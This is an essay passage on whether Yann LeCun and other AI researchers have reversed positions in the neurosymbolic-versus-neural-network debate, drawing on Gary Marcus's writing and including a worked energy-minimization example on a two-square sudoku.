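Marcus's most striking evidence of a change of mind concerns LeCun, an old opponent. In January 2026 a company called Logical Intelligence announced that LeCun would chair its technical research board. Marcus called this a complete reversal in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, writing that LeCun had joined what sounded like a neurosymbolic company, built on much the same plan that Marcus had published in 2020.

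In the announcement, LeCun said he had always thought that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem". He added that this was the basis of his energy-based models, which reason the way a JEPA plans, by minimizing an energy.

A tiny sudoku shows what this involves. Suppose two neighbouring squares can each hold 1 or 2, and must be different. Let p be the degree to which the first square holds 1, and q the degree to which the second does. An energy that is high when the squares match is

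energy = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The program starts with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, which gives an energy of 0.5. The slope for q is 2p − 1 = 0.2, and the slope for p is 2q − 1 = 0. With a step size of 1, q falls to 0.3 and the energy to 0.46. The slope for p is now −0.4 and the slope for q is still 0.2, so the next step raises p to 1 and lowers q to 0.1, for an energy of 0.1. One more step, with values kept between 0 and 1, gives p = 1 and q = 0. The first square holds 1, the second holds 2, and the energy is zero. Unlike a traditional sudoku solver, the program never tries the possible combinations one by one.

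Whether this is neurosymbolic depends on where the energy comes from. In the example, a person wrote it from a rule of the game, so it is a symbolic rule in a smooth form, like those that Logic Tensor Networks use. A network could instead learn from thousands of solved puzzles to give correct grids a low energy, and then there would be no readable rule. LeCun has argued for learning the energy. Logical Intelligence described its model, Kona, as learning from its own mistakes, and its systems as mapping out what is allowed and then finding solutions within those limits. It did not specify who or what sets the limits.

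Marcus has a better case about Logical Intelligence than about LeCun. The company also sells an agent called Aleph that generates code with machine-checkable proofs, which makes it a hybrid by most definitions. Its chief executive, Eve Bodnia, said that AGI would need energy-based models, LLMs and world models working together. But LeCun chairs a research board there. According to the same announcement, he is executive chair of AMI Labs, the company he set up after leaving Meta, which is developing the latent world models he has advocated for years. Marcus has dismissed that work as another opaque neural network, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun having changed sides completely.

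LeCun did change his emphasis on LLMs. In May 2022 he mocked Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, but he later became one of the best-known sceptics of LLMs as a path to human-level AI. Marcus finds it ironic that some of LeCun's complaints, such as poor reasoning, resemble the ones Marcus made in 2018. The two now agree on some of the weaknesses of LLMs, but LeCun's proposed solution is a different neural network trained on sensory data.

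### Sutton, Hinton and Hassabis

In September 2025 Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs imitate what people write and have no real goals or model of the world. Many listeners concluded that he no longer supported scaling. Two months later he repeated to *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbols was probably a mistake. The two positions are consistent, because Sutton wants agents that learn from their own experience, and he thinks both human text and human rules hinder this.

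Marcus gives no sign in his 2025 essay that Hinton has changed his mind, and the latest Hinton quotation in it is from 2020. In a lecture in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton still contrasted a logic-based approach to AI with one modelled on the brain, and presented today's LLMs as descendants of the small network he had trained on family trees in the 1980s.

In his post on LeCun, Marcus also cited "strong statements" that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made the day before, though he did not quote them. If Hassabis praised hybrids or world models, that would hardly be a reversal, because his company built AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, and Marcus credits it in his essay with never having taken Hinton's views too seriously.

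Many researchers have never joined either side, so they have no position to reverse. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told *Nature* that the argument is a distraction: "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better." She uses symbols because they let a robot apply what it knows to new situations, but she thinks Cyc's attempt to "turn common sense into math" was almost surely a bad idea.

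Marcus's position has shifted too. In July 2025 he wrote that keeping LLMs at the core of future systems "may be a mistake", but nine months later he called a system with an LLM at its core the biggest advance since LLMs themselves. On X, he denied that he sees the labs' use of harnesses as a failure. He counts it in favour of the hybrid approach he has promoted since 2001, while the labs see it as a way to get more out of their networks.
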